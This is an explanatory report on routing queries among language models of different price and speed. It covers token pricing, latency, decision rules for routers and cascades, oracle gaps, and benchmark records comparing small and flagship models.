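# Cost, speed and accuracy in pools of language models: what routing saves and what it loses

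## Background: model pools, prices, waiting times and the choice among them

Model routing means choosing which of several language models should answer each query. A language model is a program that reads text and writes text in reply. Developers sell these models in several sizes, which differ in accuracy, speed and price. A *model pool* is the set of models that an organisation's software can choose from for each query. The *strong model* is the most accurate in the pool and usually the most expensive. A *cheap model* is any less expensive model that might take its place.

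Sending every query to the strong model is the simplest policy, but it is often wasteful because a much cheaper model can handle many of the queries just as well. Sending too many to the cheaper model produces more wrong answers. An organisation therefore needs to find out how much money and time it can save before its answers get worse.

### Tokens and prices

Providers charge by the token, the unit into which a model splits text before processing it. A token may be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average English token at about four characters, and 1,000 tokens at roughly 750 words. The count for a given text varies from model to model because models split text differently.

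Input tokens are everything the user's software sends, including the question, instructions, attached documents and the earlier conversation. Output tokens are what the model generates, and they cost more. Many current models also generate reasoning tokens to work through the problem before answering. The user normally does not see these but pays for them at the output rate. In an example from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a response used 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. The visible answer was only 162 tokens, perhaps 120 words, but the user would pay for about seven times as many. A hard problem can take tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Google also charges for reasoning at the output rate, and its price list gives the output price as "including thinking tokens".

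Cached input tokens are the cheapest kind. A provider can store, in a *prompt cache*, its processing of text that a model has already read, and charge less when the same text is sent again. Under Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. Each later reading costs a tenth of the normal price on most models, and as little as a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2, the company's current top model.

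The table shows *list prices*, the amounts a provider charges per million tokens, for a cheap, a middle and a top model from each of two companies. The prices are the standard rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models* and on Anthropic's price page in November 2026. GPT-6 Luna is from a slightly older series than the other two OpenAI models, and its list price is a twentieth of the middle model's.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | One ordinary query |
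|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna (cheap) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.0006 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol (middle) | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.012 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra (top) | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $0.048 |
| Anthropic Claude Haiku 5.5 (cheap) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.0006 |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middle) | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.012 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 (top) | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $0.048 |

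The ordinary query in the last column might be a customer's e-mail and a page of company rules, 1,000 tokens in all, to which the model responds with 700 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token reply. On either middle model, the input costs 1,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $0.002 and the output 1,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.01. A million such queries cost $600 on a cheap model, $12,000 on a middle one and $48,000 on a top one. These figures are calculated as if every model wrote the same number of tokens. In practice the number varies between models, so actual costs can differ greatly from those calculated from list prices.

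A prompt cache works only for the model that filled it, so switching to a cheaper model in the middle of a conversation can raise the cost. Suppose a conversation has grown to 50,000 tokens, all of them in Fable 5.2's cache. Another reply of 1,000 tokens from Fable costs five cents, one for rereading the conversation and four for the output. Sonnet 5.5 has a quarter of Fable's list price, but it would have to read the whole conversation uncached, so the same reply would cost eleven cents, ten for the reading and one for the output. Switching to Haiku 5.5 would still save money, because the turn would cost just over half a cent.

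Prices also change quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of its then-new model, by roughly 80% three weeks after launch, when American providers were under pressure from cheaper Chinese models. The dollar savings in a year-old study are therefore a poor guide to what the same method would save now. The price ratio between the cheap and the strong model matters more, but it changes too.

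### Waiting times

*Latency* is the time a user waits while a model works through two stages. During prefill, the model processes the whole input, many tokens at once. During decode, it generates the output one token at a time. For every output token, the hardware must read all the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory, so a larger model has more to read. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small model whose 7 billion weights fill 14 gigabytes. A chip that reads about 2,000 gigabytes a second needs at least 7 milliseconds per token. At the same memory speed, a model ten times as large would need 70 milliseconds, though providers can shorten this by spreading the model over many chips.

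The usual measures follow these stages. *Time to first token* runs from the sending of the request to the arrival of the first token of output. *Time per output token* is the average gap between the tokens after that. For an answer of n tokens,

total wait = time to first token + (n − 1) × time per output token.

Lian and colleagues give the usual targets for chat as half a second to two seconds for the first token and 50 to 100 milliseconds for each later one. For voice and coding assistants, they give a first-token target of under 200 milliseconds. An agent is a program that calls a model many times in a row to carry out a task. Nobody reads the words as they appear, so only the total time matters.

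Time to first token includes more than the model's own processing. When the research group Epoch AI timed several models, its measurements also included the upload, the network, queueing inside the provider's systems and the return trip. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) emphasizes that a request queued behind other work has a long time to first token even if the machine processes it quickly once its turn comes. A cheap, fast model can therefore be slow to answer when too many users choose it.

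Which of two models starts answering sooner can depend on the length of the prompt. Epoch AI estimated that, with reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol took 1.32 seconds to begin answering a 50,000-token prompt, while its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, took 2.34 seconds. At 850,000 tokens the newer model was faster, at an estimated 15.14 seconds against 17.43.

Hidden reasoning makes users wait longer to see an answer. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) therefore distinguishes the time to the first token from the time to the first *visible* token. If the 700 reasoning tokens of the ordinary query above take 50 milliseconds each, the user waits 35 seconds for visible text, even if the model starts generating immediately.

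Prices also depend on speed. Anthropic's fast mode generates output up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, and its batch service gives a 50% discount to customers who can wait for their results. OpenAI discounts eligible background work by 30% for a two-hour completion window and by 40% for an eight-hour one.

### Why an organisation has several models

Providers sell models in several sizes because customers' tasks differ. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for high-volume, delay-sensitive work such as classification and extraction, and Fable 5.2 for demanding reasoning and long projects. Similarly, OpenAI's *Models*, a guide to the GPT-5.6 series, recommended the flagship for complex reasoning and coding, a middle model to balance intelligence and cost, and the smallest for "cost-sensitive, high-volume workloads".

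The most expensive model is also not the best at everything, even by its maker's account. In the benchmark table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable leads most of the tests, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats it on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Fable leads when graders use a fixed list of criteria, but Claude Opus 5.5, at half the price, is slightly ahead on the test's Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons. A company has reason to choose tests that favor its newest product, so these exceptions carry some weight.

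An organisation whose teams pick models for their own tasks thus tends to accumulate a pool without planning one. Old models also stay in it. Anthropic still lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 and $75 per million tokens, nearly twice the price of its current top model, and a team that built its software around Opus 4.1 and never revisited the choice pays that price. Most models now also have adjustable reasoning effort, which sets how much they reason before answering. OpenAI offers five levels on GPT-6.1 Sol and six on GPT-6.1 Terra, so these two models alone provide eleven options with different costs and waiting times. Once teams share such a pool, somebody has to decide which option handles each query.

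### Routers, cascades and the yardsticks for judging them

Suppose a pool contains three models, Small, Medium and Large, which cost 0.06, 1.2 and 4.8 cents a query, as in the price table. Each model answers the same four queries.

| Model | Query A | Query B | Query C | Query D | Right answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | right | wrong | wrong | right | 2 of 4 | 0.24 cents |
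| Medium | right | right | wrong | wrong | 2 of 4 | 4.8 cents |
| Large | right | right | right | wrong | 3 of 4 | 19.2 cents |

The *best single model* is the one with the highest average score when it answers every query, here Large. It is the natural baseline because an organisation can always use it for every query and skip selection. An option is on the *Pareto frontier* if no alternative is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. On accuracy and cost, Small and Large are both on the frontier. Medium is not, because Small answers as many queries correctly at a twentieth of the cost.

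An *oracle* is a hypothetical chooser with advance knowledge of which models will answer correctly, and it picks the cheapest of them. It would give A and D to Small, B to Medium and C to Large, getting all four right for 6.12 cents. That is one more right answer than Large gets, for less than a third of the cost. The gain comes from *complementarity*, the extent to which some models succeed where others fail, and it depends partly on Medium, which looked worthless on the averages. The *oracle gap* is the difference in accuracy between the oracle and a real alternative. For Large, it is 25 percentage points.

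A *router* is a rule or trained predictor that picks one model for a query before any model has answered. Unlike an oracle, which nobody can build, its choice is a guess based on the query alone. Suppose a router makes the oracle's choice for A, B and C but misclassifies D as hard and sends it to Large. Three of the four answers are correct, at a total cost of 10.86 cents. This matches the accuracy of the best single model at 57% of its cost and takes Large off the frontier, but accuracy is still 25 points below the oracle's.

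A *cascade* sends each query to a cheap model first, checks the answer, and calls a stronger model if the check fails. With Small in front of Large and a check that makes no mistakes, B and C would go on to Large, and the cascade would get all four queries right for 9.84 cents. Its *escalation share*, the fraction of queries that reach the strong model, would be one half. But real checks make mistakes. If the check accepts Small's wrong answer to B, the cascade gets three right and the cost falls to 5.04 cents. If it rejects Small's right answer to D, Large replaces that answer with a wrong one and the cost rises to 14.64 cents. These figures leave out the cost of the check and the added waiting time. Whoever sent query C waits for Small, then for the check, then for Large.

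The idea is much older than language models. In *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1976), the computer scientist John Rice described the general task as finding a rule that maps a problem's measurable features to whichever algorithm in a given set will perform best on it. The approach worked well on logic problems in which a solver must find out whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a long formula. A solver that is fast on one formula can be far too slow on another. In *SATzilla* (2008), Lin Xu, Frank Hutter and colleagues described a program that measured features of each formula, used them to predict how long each solver in its portfolio would take, and ran the one with the shortest predicted time. It won three gold medals at the 2007 competition for such solvers, so choosing a solver for each formula beat relying on the best single one. The analogy with language models is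 limited because anyone can quickly check a satisfying assignment, so a bad choice of solver mostly wastes time, whereas a language model's wrong answer often looks just like a right one.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether choosing among language models is as worthwhile as choosing among logic solvers was, and it is easy to mistake a figure of one kind for another. Theory can establish the conditions under which a mixed pool matches or beats its best model. Benchmark records, which store many models' answers to the same questions, show how often those conditions hold and how much an oracle would gain. Experiments measure how much of that gain a real router or cascade captures. Because inventors usually test their own methods, it also matters whether a method keeps its lead when others retest it on common data, and whether "no loss of quality" on average conceals losses on particular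 kinds of query.

Claims about cost and speed need their own evidence. Billing studies check savings calculated from list prices against the *cost per task*, which is what an organisation pays to complete a piece of work, including reasoning tokens, retries and checks. Serving experiments measure how waiting times change when many queries share a limited number of machines. Some evidence also comes from companies that route real traffic, as OpenAI has done in ChatGPT. How useful their reports are depends on what they measured and what alternative they compared it with.

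## Theory: when a mixed pool beats its best model

A mixed pool can beat its best model in two ways. It can give more right answers, if a cheaper model sometimes succeeds where the best one fails, or it can give about as many for less money. One rule covers both cases once an organisation has decided how much money a right answer is worth.

### The λ rule

Let q be the probability that the cheap model answers a particular query correctly, and Q the same probability for the strong model. Let c and C be what the two models cost on that query. An organisation that cares about both quality and cost can maximise

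quality − λ × cost,

where λ (lambda) is the amount of quality that a unit of money has to buy before it is worth spending. On this query the cheap model is worth q − λc and the strong model Q − λC. The strong model is the better choice only when

Q − q > λ(C − c),

which means that its expected gain in quality must exceed λ times the extra cost.

Suppose a right answer is worth a dollar to a company, so that λ is 1 per dollar. For the ordinary query in the price table above, Claude Fable 5.2 costs 3.6 cents more than Sonnet 5.5, so Fable is worth calling if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 3.6 percentage points. If a right answer is worth ten dollars, the gain only has to exceed 0.36 points. Cost can also stand for waiting time, but the wait depends on how many other queries are using the same machines, which the section on serving experiments covers.

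Few organisations know what a right answer is worth to them, but most have a budget, and the budget determines λ. The organisation ranks its queries by the quality gained per extra dollar and upgrades them from the top until the money runs out. λ is the quality gained per extra dollar on the last query upgraded. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) reach the same rule in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* by minimising cost while keeping average quality above a target.

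The λ rule differs from a common shortcut, which is to upgrade every query on which the cheap model's predicted quality falls below a fixed threshold. Suppose two kinds of query are equally common and cost the same extra amount to upgrade. Upgrading raises quality from 0.79 to 0.80 on the first kind and from 0.81 to 1.00 on the second. With a threshold of 0.80, the router upgrades the first kind and gains 0.01, whereas under the λ rule it upgrades the second and gains 0.19. By the same logic, a query too hard for either model should go to the cheap one.

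### What random mixing already achieves

An organisation can get part of the way from the cheap model to the strong one without predicting anything. It sends a random fraction p of its queries to the strong model and the rest to the cheap one. If the cheap model's average accuracy is a and the strong model's is A, then

cost per query = (1 − p)c + pC
accuracy = (1 − p)a + pA.

Accuracy and cost both change linearly with p, so as p rises from 0 to 1 the results trace a straight line between the two models on a graph of accuracy against cost. Random routing can reach any point on that line.

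Suppose a cheap model answers 70% of queries correctly at a cost of 1 per query, and a strong model answers 90% correctly at a cost of 5. Sending a random 40% of queries to the strong model and the rest to the cheap one gives 78% accuracy at an average cost of 2.6. A vendor could truthfully advertise this as 87% of the strong model's accuracy for 52% of the price, although the system has no way to distinguish easy queries from hard ones. If a router reached 84% at the same average cost, including the cost of running it, its choice of queries would account for the six points above random routing.

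The line is also a stricter test for models than the Pareto frontier. A third model that costs 3 and is right 75% of the time would be on the frontier, but an even random mix of the other two also costs 3 and is right 80% of the time. The third model is worth adding only if a router can find the queries that suit it.

A router can estimate probabilities accurately and still do no better than assigning queries at random. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that is right 90% of the time, a strong one that is right 99% of the time, and a router that can't distinguish between queries. The router predicts a 90% chance of success for the cheap model on every query. This prediction is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches the observed frequency, but it doesn't help the router choose. To reach 98% accuracy, the system has to send 89% of its traffic to the strong model. Even if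 that model costs 25 times as much, this saves only about 11% compared with using it for every query. To save more at the same accuracy, the router needs discrimination, the ability to identify the queries on which the models will perform differently.

### What a router and a cascade cost

Let e be the escalation share, r the cost of running the router on a query, and v the cost of checking an answer. A router pays for one model per query:

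cost of a router = r + (1 − e)c + eC.

A cascade pays for the cheap model and the check on every query, and for the strong model on the escalated ones:

cost of a cascade = c + v + eC.

The table uses c = 1, r = 0.05, v = 0.2 and e = 0.4, first with a strong model that costs five times as much as the cheap one and then with one that costs twenty times as much.

| Strong model's cost | Router | Saving | Cascade | Saving |
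|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 5 | 0.05 + 0.6 + 2 = 2.65 | 47% | 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.20 | 36% |
| C = 20 | 0.05 + 0.6 + 8 = 8.65 | 57% | 1 + 0.2 + 8 = 9.20 | 54% |

At the same escalation share the cascade costs 0.55 more in both rows, because it also pays the cheap model for the queries that it escalates and because the check costs more than the router. This difference matters much less when the strong model is expensive. Dividing the formulas by C gives the savings directly:

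saving of a router = (1 − e) − [r + (1 − e)c]/C
saving of a cascade = (1 − e) − (c + v)/C.

Neither system can save more than 1 − e, here 60%, because the 40% of queries that reach the strong model still cost the full price. With C = 20 both systems are already close to this limit, so making the cheap model even cheaper would barely help. Reducing the escalation share to e = 0.2 would raise the cascade's saving to 74%.

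A cascade may need to escalate less often than a router because it sees an answer before it decides, so the assumption of equal escalation shares may not hold. If the router escalates 40% of queries, the cascade is cheaper when it escalates less than about 37% at C = 20, or less than 29% at C = 5.

A cascade can also cost more than using the strong model for everything. It saves money only if c + v + eC is less than C, which means

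e < 1 − (c + v)/C.

In the example, the limit is 76% with C = 5 and 94% with C = 20. This test is sufficient for a pair of models, but it can mislead in longer cascades. Elbakoury and colleagues construct a case with models that cost 1, 2 and 100, in which the check accepts the first model's answer on only 10% of queries. Removing the first model raises the average cost from 12.8 to 22, because the second model's check rejects the answers to those same queries and sends them to the model that costs 100. The test leaves out this cost when it compares the first model only with the second. Deciding whether to keep a model in a longer cascade therefore requires comparing the cost of the whole cascade with and without it.

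The formulas also assume that every query costs the same on a given model. Hard queries are often longer, so counting queries understates the escalation share. In another of Elbakoury and colleagues' examples, the strong model is 25 times as expensive per token and receives only 2% of queries. If all queries were equally long, routing would cut the bill by a factor of nearly 17 compared with using the strong model alone. If the queries sent to the strong model use 100 times as many tokens as the others, the factor is only 1.46, a saving of 32%. Those 2% of queries would account for 67% of the bill for the strong model alone, so routing the rest elsewhere could save at most 33%.

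### How good the check has to be

The cost formulas treat the escalation share as given, but it depends on the accuracy the organisation requires and how well the check detects mistakes. Ahuja (2026), in *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference*, works out when a cascade can meet its requirements. Suppose a cheap model is right 60% of the time, a strong model is right 95% of the time, and the organisation requires 93%. To reach that target, the cascade has to escalate 94% of queries if the check is useless and escalates at random, 35% if it is perfect and escalates only wrong answers, and somewhere in between with any real check.

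The cost limit then determines whether the check is good enough. With C = 5, the cascade must reach 93% accuracy while escalating fewer than 76% of queries, so it needs a check clearly better than chance. With C = 20, almost any check is good enough, though a poor one saves almost nothing. If the cheap model and its check together cost more than about 65% of the strong model's price, no check can make the cascade worthwhile.

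A better check can be too expensive. One common method is to ask the cheap model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree, which multiplies c. For the same pair of models and a price ratio of 30, Ahuja calculates that the organisation can afford between about 2 and 20 answers, depending on how well agreement indicates a correct answer. On hardware that the organisation already owns, extra runs of a small model may cost almost nothing. The cascade is then always affordable, and how much it saves depends on the quality of the check.

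These calculations assume that the strong model is as accurate on the escalated queries as on all the others, which is usually too optimistic. In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, half the queries are easy and half are hard. The cheap model answers all the easy ones correctly, and a perfect check accepts exactly those answers. The strong model also gets every easy query right but only 20% of the hard ones, so its overall accuracy is 60%. Using that average for the escalated half gives the cascade an expected accuracy of 80%. Its real accuracy is 60%, because the strong model receives only hard queries. The cascade therefore saves money but is no more accurate than the strong model alone.

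Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, turns this into an exact measure of what a confidence score is worth. The score ranks queries by how sure the cheap model seems to be, and the cascade escalates the least certain ones first. Bouchard measures the score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one of 1. For two models with accuracies a and A, the gain over random escalation, averaged over all escalation shares from 0 to 1, is

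a(1 − a)(S − ½) − A(1 − A)(T − ½),

where S is the AUROC of the score for the cheap model's answers, and T is the AUROC of that same score for the strong model's answers.

With a = 0.6, A = 0.8 and S = 0.8, the first term is 7.2 percentage points. If the score carries no information about the strong model, T is 0.5 and the cascade keeps the whole gain. If the score mostly reflects how hard the question is for any model, T may also be 0.8, and the gain falls to 2.4 points. The check detects the cheap model's mistakes equally well in both cases, but in the second it sends the strong model many questions that the strong model will also get wrong. Testing the check only on the cheap model's answers would not reveal this difference.

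### Three levels of opportunity

A cascade with a perfect check can also beat the strong model on accuracy. If two models are each right half the time and their mistakes are independent, such a cascade is right 75% of the time, the same as the oracle, because it fails only when both models fail. A router may be unable to capture any of that gain because it chooses before either model answers. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) accordingly classifies methods by when they decide and what information they use.

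Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, separate three quantities that discussions of routing often run together, all of them measured against the best single model:

- The *oracle's gain* is the best single model's oracle gap.
- The *best possible router's gain* is what a perfect decision-maker could achieve with a stated set of information available before any model answers, such as the text of the query or a topic label.
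- The *trained router's gain* is what an actual router achieves on queries that it did not see in training.

An identity shows where the oracle's gain comes from:

oracle's gain = probability that the best single model is wrong and at least one other model is right.

The oracle beats the best single model only on queries that the best model gets wrong and another model gets right. In the four-query example of the previous section, the whole gain comes from query D, which Large gets wrong and Small gets right.

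The best possible router works out each model's chance of success given the available information and picks the highest. Its gain must satisfy

0 ≤ best possible router's gain ≤ oracle's gain.

The best possible router's accuracy gain over the best single model is at least zero, because the router can ignore its information and always use that model. The gain is at most the oracle's, because the router still picks one model per query, and the oracle gets a query right whenever any model does. The gain is zero if the best single model is always the most likely to be right, whatever information the router has. It equals the oracle's gain only if the information always lets the router pick a model that is right whenever any model in the pool is.

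A trained router can't do better than the best possible router with the same information, and it can do worse than always using the best single model. If it overestimates the weaker models, it sends them questions that they get wrong and the best model would have gotten right.

Suppose half of a firm's queries concern mathematics and half concern law. One model answers 90% of the mathematics queries and 60% of the law queries correctly, the other answers 60% and 90%, and their mistakes are independent within each topic.

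| Who chooses | Information | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, always | none | 75% | 0 points |
| Trained router | topic, misread on one query in five | 84% | 9 points |
| Best possible router | topic, always read correctly | 90% | 15 points |
| Oracle | which answers will be right | 96% | 21 points |

Better training could recover the six points between the trained router and the best possible router using only the topic. Recovering the last six points would require information that the topic does not contain.

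Sometimes no advance information could help a router choose. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, considers ten models that each have an independent 10% chance of answering a query correctly. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65.1%, but a router must pick one model and has a 10% chance of being right whichever it picks. If all queries are like this, the oracle gains 55.1 points over the best single model, while even the best possible router gains nothing.

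The oracle's accuracy in this example also depends on how much the models' successes overlap. It would be only 10% if all ten models always succeeded on the same occasions, and 100% if no two ever succeeded together. The overlap doesn't change the models' individual success rates or the best accuracy a router can achieve.

Chen estimated how much an oracle gains by seeing answers before it chooses, using 30 recorded answers per question from each of eleven open models. The oracle saw one independent answer from every model. It was compared with a chooser that knew each model's success rate on every question but had to pick before seeing an answer. The oracle's advantage was 0.4 percentage points on school mathematics, 3.5 on competition mathematics and 5.1 on graduate-level science questions. No router could close this part of the oracle gap. The models ran at a low randomness setting, so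 the advantage could well be larger for models whose answers vary more.

All three levels so far concern only accuracy. Shihab and colleagues show that the same inequality holds if each answer's score is its quality minus λ times its cost. With this score, routing can be worthwhile even when one model is at least as accurate as the others on every query. Suppose the strong model is right on every query and the cheap model on half of them. The oracle's gain in accuracy is zero, because the strong model makes no errors. But a router that could recognise the half that the cheap model gets right would keep 100% accuracy at a little over half the price of always using the strong model.

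A router's poor performance is weak evidence that a pool offers nothing, because the router may have had too little training data or a poor learning method. A better router could then find a pattern in the same information. A large oracle gain is equally weak evidence that a router will do well. When Shihab and colleagues measured the levels on eight small models, trained routers recovered only a small part of the oracle's gain (see the section on retests).

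### The best policies for given estimates

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, derive the best policy for a router, for a cascade and for a combination of the two. In each case the system estimates each model's quality and cost on the query and must stay within an average budget.

For routing, the λ rule extends to any number of models. The router scores each model by its estimated quality minus λ times its estimated cost, and picks the one with the highest score. In one example, two models cost 0.9 and 1, and their estimated qualities on general queries are 0.8 and 0.9. With λ = 1, they tie at −0.1. Always choosing the cheaper model would leave part of the budget unspent, and always choosing the more expensive one might exceed it. The best policy therefore splits the tied queries at random, in the proportion that uses up the budget.

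After the first answer, a cascade has already paid for the cheap model, so only the cost of continuing matters. It should continue if the expected gain exceeds λ times the strong model's whole cost C, plus the cost of any further check. Using the difference C − c, as a router does, leads to too many escalations. In Dekoninck and colleagues' example, the first model's answer looks only 30% likely to be right, and the second model would raise expected quality to 0.6 at a cost of 2. At λ = 0.1, the gain of 0.3 exceeds the weighted cost of 0.2, so the cascade continues, but at λ = 1 the weighted cost is 2 and it stops.

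In a longer cascade, the policy compares stopping with running one more model, two more, and so on, because the next model may be poor at this query and the one after it excellent. It values a series of models by the expected quality of the best answer among them, minus λ times their total cost. Most earlier cascades escalated whenever confidence fell below a fixed threshold, which is the best policy only if the estimates for the later models don't depend on the query. Bouchard adds that, for such thresholds to be set well, the accuracy gained per extra dollar must be the same at each one. Otherwise, moving some escalations from one threshold to another would raise accuracy without raising total cost.

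*Cascade routing*, the combined policy, can start with any model, skip models and go back to a cheaper one. Suppose two models cost 0.5 and 1 and have estimated qualities of 0.5 and 0.8. With λ = 0.1, the cheap model scores 0.45, the strong model 0.70 and the pair together 0.65, so the system calls the strong model first. If the answer looks so bad that the quality estimate drops to 0.1, the system then tries the cheap model. An ordinary cascade would have started with the cheap model, and a router would have returned the strong model's bad answer.

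With this freedom, a system with eleven models has 2,048 possible sets to choose from, and it has to choose without using much computing time. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that if adding a model to a set lowers the set's score on a query, the system can ignore every larger set that contains all of those models, including the added one.

Their policy is optimal in a narrower sense than the word suggests. The proofs take the estimates as given, and at each step the policy treats its current estimates as fixed, ignoring what it may learn from the next answer. Suppose a cheap model costs 1 and is right 60% of the time, and a strong model costs 5, is right 90% of the time and never fails where the cheap one succeeds. A free and perfect check is available, and λ is 0.05. The cheap model scores 0.55, the strong model 0.65 and the pair 0.60, so the policy would call the strong model at once. But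 starting with the cheap model and escalating only its failures gives the same 90% accuracy at an average cost of 3, for a score of 0.75. The policy undervalues this option because it charges the pair for two calls on every query, although 60% of queries would need only one. Dekoninck and colleagues tune a separate λ for each step on past data, which can correct the mistake here, because a higher λ at the first step would make the system start with the cheap model.

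The accuracy of the estimates matters even more. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this with recorded answers from eleven older models, including GPT-4, creating estimates of quality and cost by adding random noise to the true values. They scored each policy by its average quality across a range of budgets. A straight-line mix of the models, which needs no estimates, scored 70.5. With low noise, routing scored 83.3 and cascade routing 87.3. With high noise, routing scored 72.5 and cascade routing 74.2, while a cascade with fixed thresholds fell to 69.7, below the straight-line mix.

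Which policy does better also depends on whether the system has good information before a model answers or only afterwards. On SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems, the system had poor information beforehand, but the researchers gave it a perfect check afterwards by running the benchmark's own tests on each proposed fix. With ten coding systems to choose from, routing scored 40.5, no better than the straight line, and cascade routing scored 54.2. On a mixture of mathematics and programming questions, the system knew beforehand which kind each question was and could pick a specialised model. Routing and cascade routing both scored 58.2, against 45.2 for the line and 47.0 for a cascade with fixed thresholds.

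### How predictable are model failures?

A router can use theory to choose the right model once it has an estimate of each model's chance of success, but theory cannot provide that estimate. Two pools with the same prices, average accuracies and oracle gain can offer very different savings, depending on whether the router can predict from what it observes which queries the cheap model will get wrong. Only experiments can show whether such prediction is possible, and the result may change with the models, the queries and the information available.

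Whether a pool beats its best model also depends on which mistakes the router can foresee. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 routing methods and concludes that they mostly learn broad patterns, such as which models are generally good at a kind of task, and struggle to identify which model will succeed on a particular hard query. It suggests giving routers evidence from an attempt at the task, such as part of an answer. That would make them more like cascades and add to their cost.

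A model's internal activity may also provide useful evidence before it writes anything. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes a probe, a small predictor that uses this activity to estimate whether the coming answer will be right. Using the probe to choose between a 7-billion-weight mathematics model and a larger general model matched the larger model's 91.2% accuracy, well above what random mixing achieved, at 17% lower cost. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, so a customer who reaches a model only through a provider's ordinary text service would have to rely on the query itself or pay for a first answer.

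## Benchmark records: how far models differ in what they get right

The most direct way to measure how much the models in a pool differ is to give them all the same questions. Researchers grade every answer and record the grades and costs in a table like the four-query one in the background section, but with thousands of rows. Anyone can then use the table to calculate what a router would have scored and spent, without paying for new answers.

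The grading method depends on the question. A program can compare a number or a chosen option with the correct one, and it can run tests on code. For open-ended questions, researchers usually ask another language model to judge the answer.

### Two generations of records

Qitian Jason Hu and colleagues released RouterBench, an early and widely used set of such records, in 2024. It holds roughly 400,000 graded answers from 11 models to about 36,500 questions. The models include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the first two generations of Claude, and the questions come from eight fairly easy test sets. It is now mainly of historical interest, although researchers still test routers on it.

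*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and harder collection built from 33 models and 21 test sets. The models are divided into two pools. Twenty small open models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, answered 15 of the test sets, and 13 flagship models from eight providers answered 10. The two pools produced just over 390,000 answers, which required about $2,800 in provider charges and 1,000 hours on graphics processors.

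Li and colleagues left out tests that the flagship models had nearly mastered and tests on which all the small models did badly. This makes the models easier to compare but removes many questions that every model gets right or every model gets wrong. A company whose customers mostly ask easy questions can expect smaller differences in accuracy between its models, and therefore more chances to use the cheap ones.

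### Which models lead at what

The best small model on average was Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table compares it with the leader on eight of the tests.

| Subject | Test | Leading small model | Leader's score | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME | Qwen3-8B and Intern-S1-mini | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Mathematics | MATH-500 | GLM-Z1 | 94.6% | 93.6% |
| Code | MBPP | Qwen2.5-Coder | 76.0% | 54.7% |
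| Code | LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-8B | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| Logic | Knights and Knaves | Intern-S1-mini | 79.4% | 77.0% |
| Logic | BBH | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3 | 89.4% | 84.0% |
| Knowledge | GPQA | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3 | 60.6% | 57.6% |
| Knowledge | FinQA | Qwen3-8B | 74.5% | 74.5% |

Most of the leads over Qwen3-8B are small. The exception is MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, where the specialised coding model is 21 points ahead. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder programming problems, the same model scores 27.9%, 40 points behind Qwen3-8B. A router that sent everything labelled "code" to the coding model would gain accuracy on MBPP but lose more on LiveCodeBench.

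A model's advertised speciality can also be a poor guide to what it does well. Fin-R1, a model trained for financial reasoning, ties for first place on the programming test HumanEval but trails Qwen3-8B by almost six points on FinQA, a test of financial questions. A medical version of Llama 3.1 scores 68.5% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, barely above the ordinary version's 68.3%. Size is not a reliable guide either. In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting*, Xu, Zhao and Xie (2026) compared three sizes of Qwen3 and found that the larger models were not the most accurate on every task.

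Among the flagship models, GPT-5 had the highest average. The next table compares it with a much cheaper open model, Qwen3-235B. Each cost is the total for running the whole test.

| Test | GPT-5 | Cost | Qwen3-235B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 88.3% | $4.57 | 76.7% | $0.31 |
| LiveMathBench (mathematics) | 79.3% | $4.09 | 76.0% | $0.23 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 86.5% | $54.92 | 64.2% | $1.04 |
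| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | 15.8% | $24.27 | 16.2% | $1.36 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 84.9% | $7.94 | 58.6% | $0.07 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 26.3% | $137.59 | 9.2% | $4.51 |
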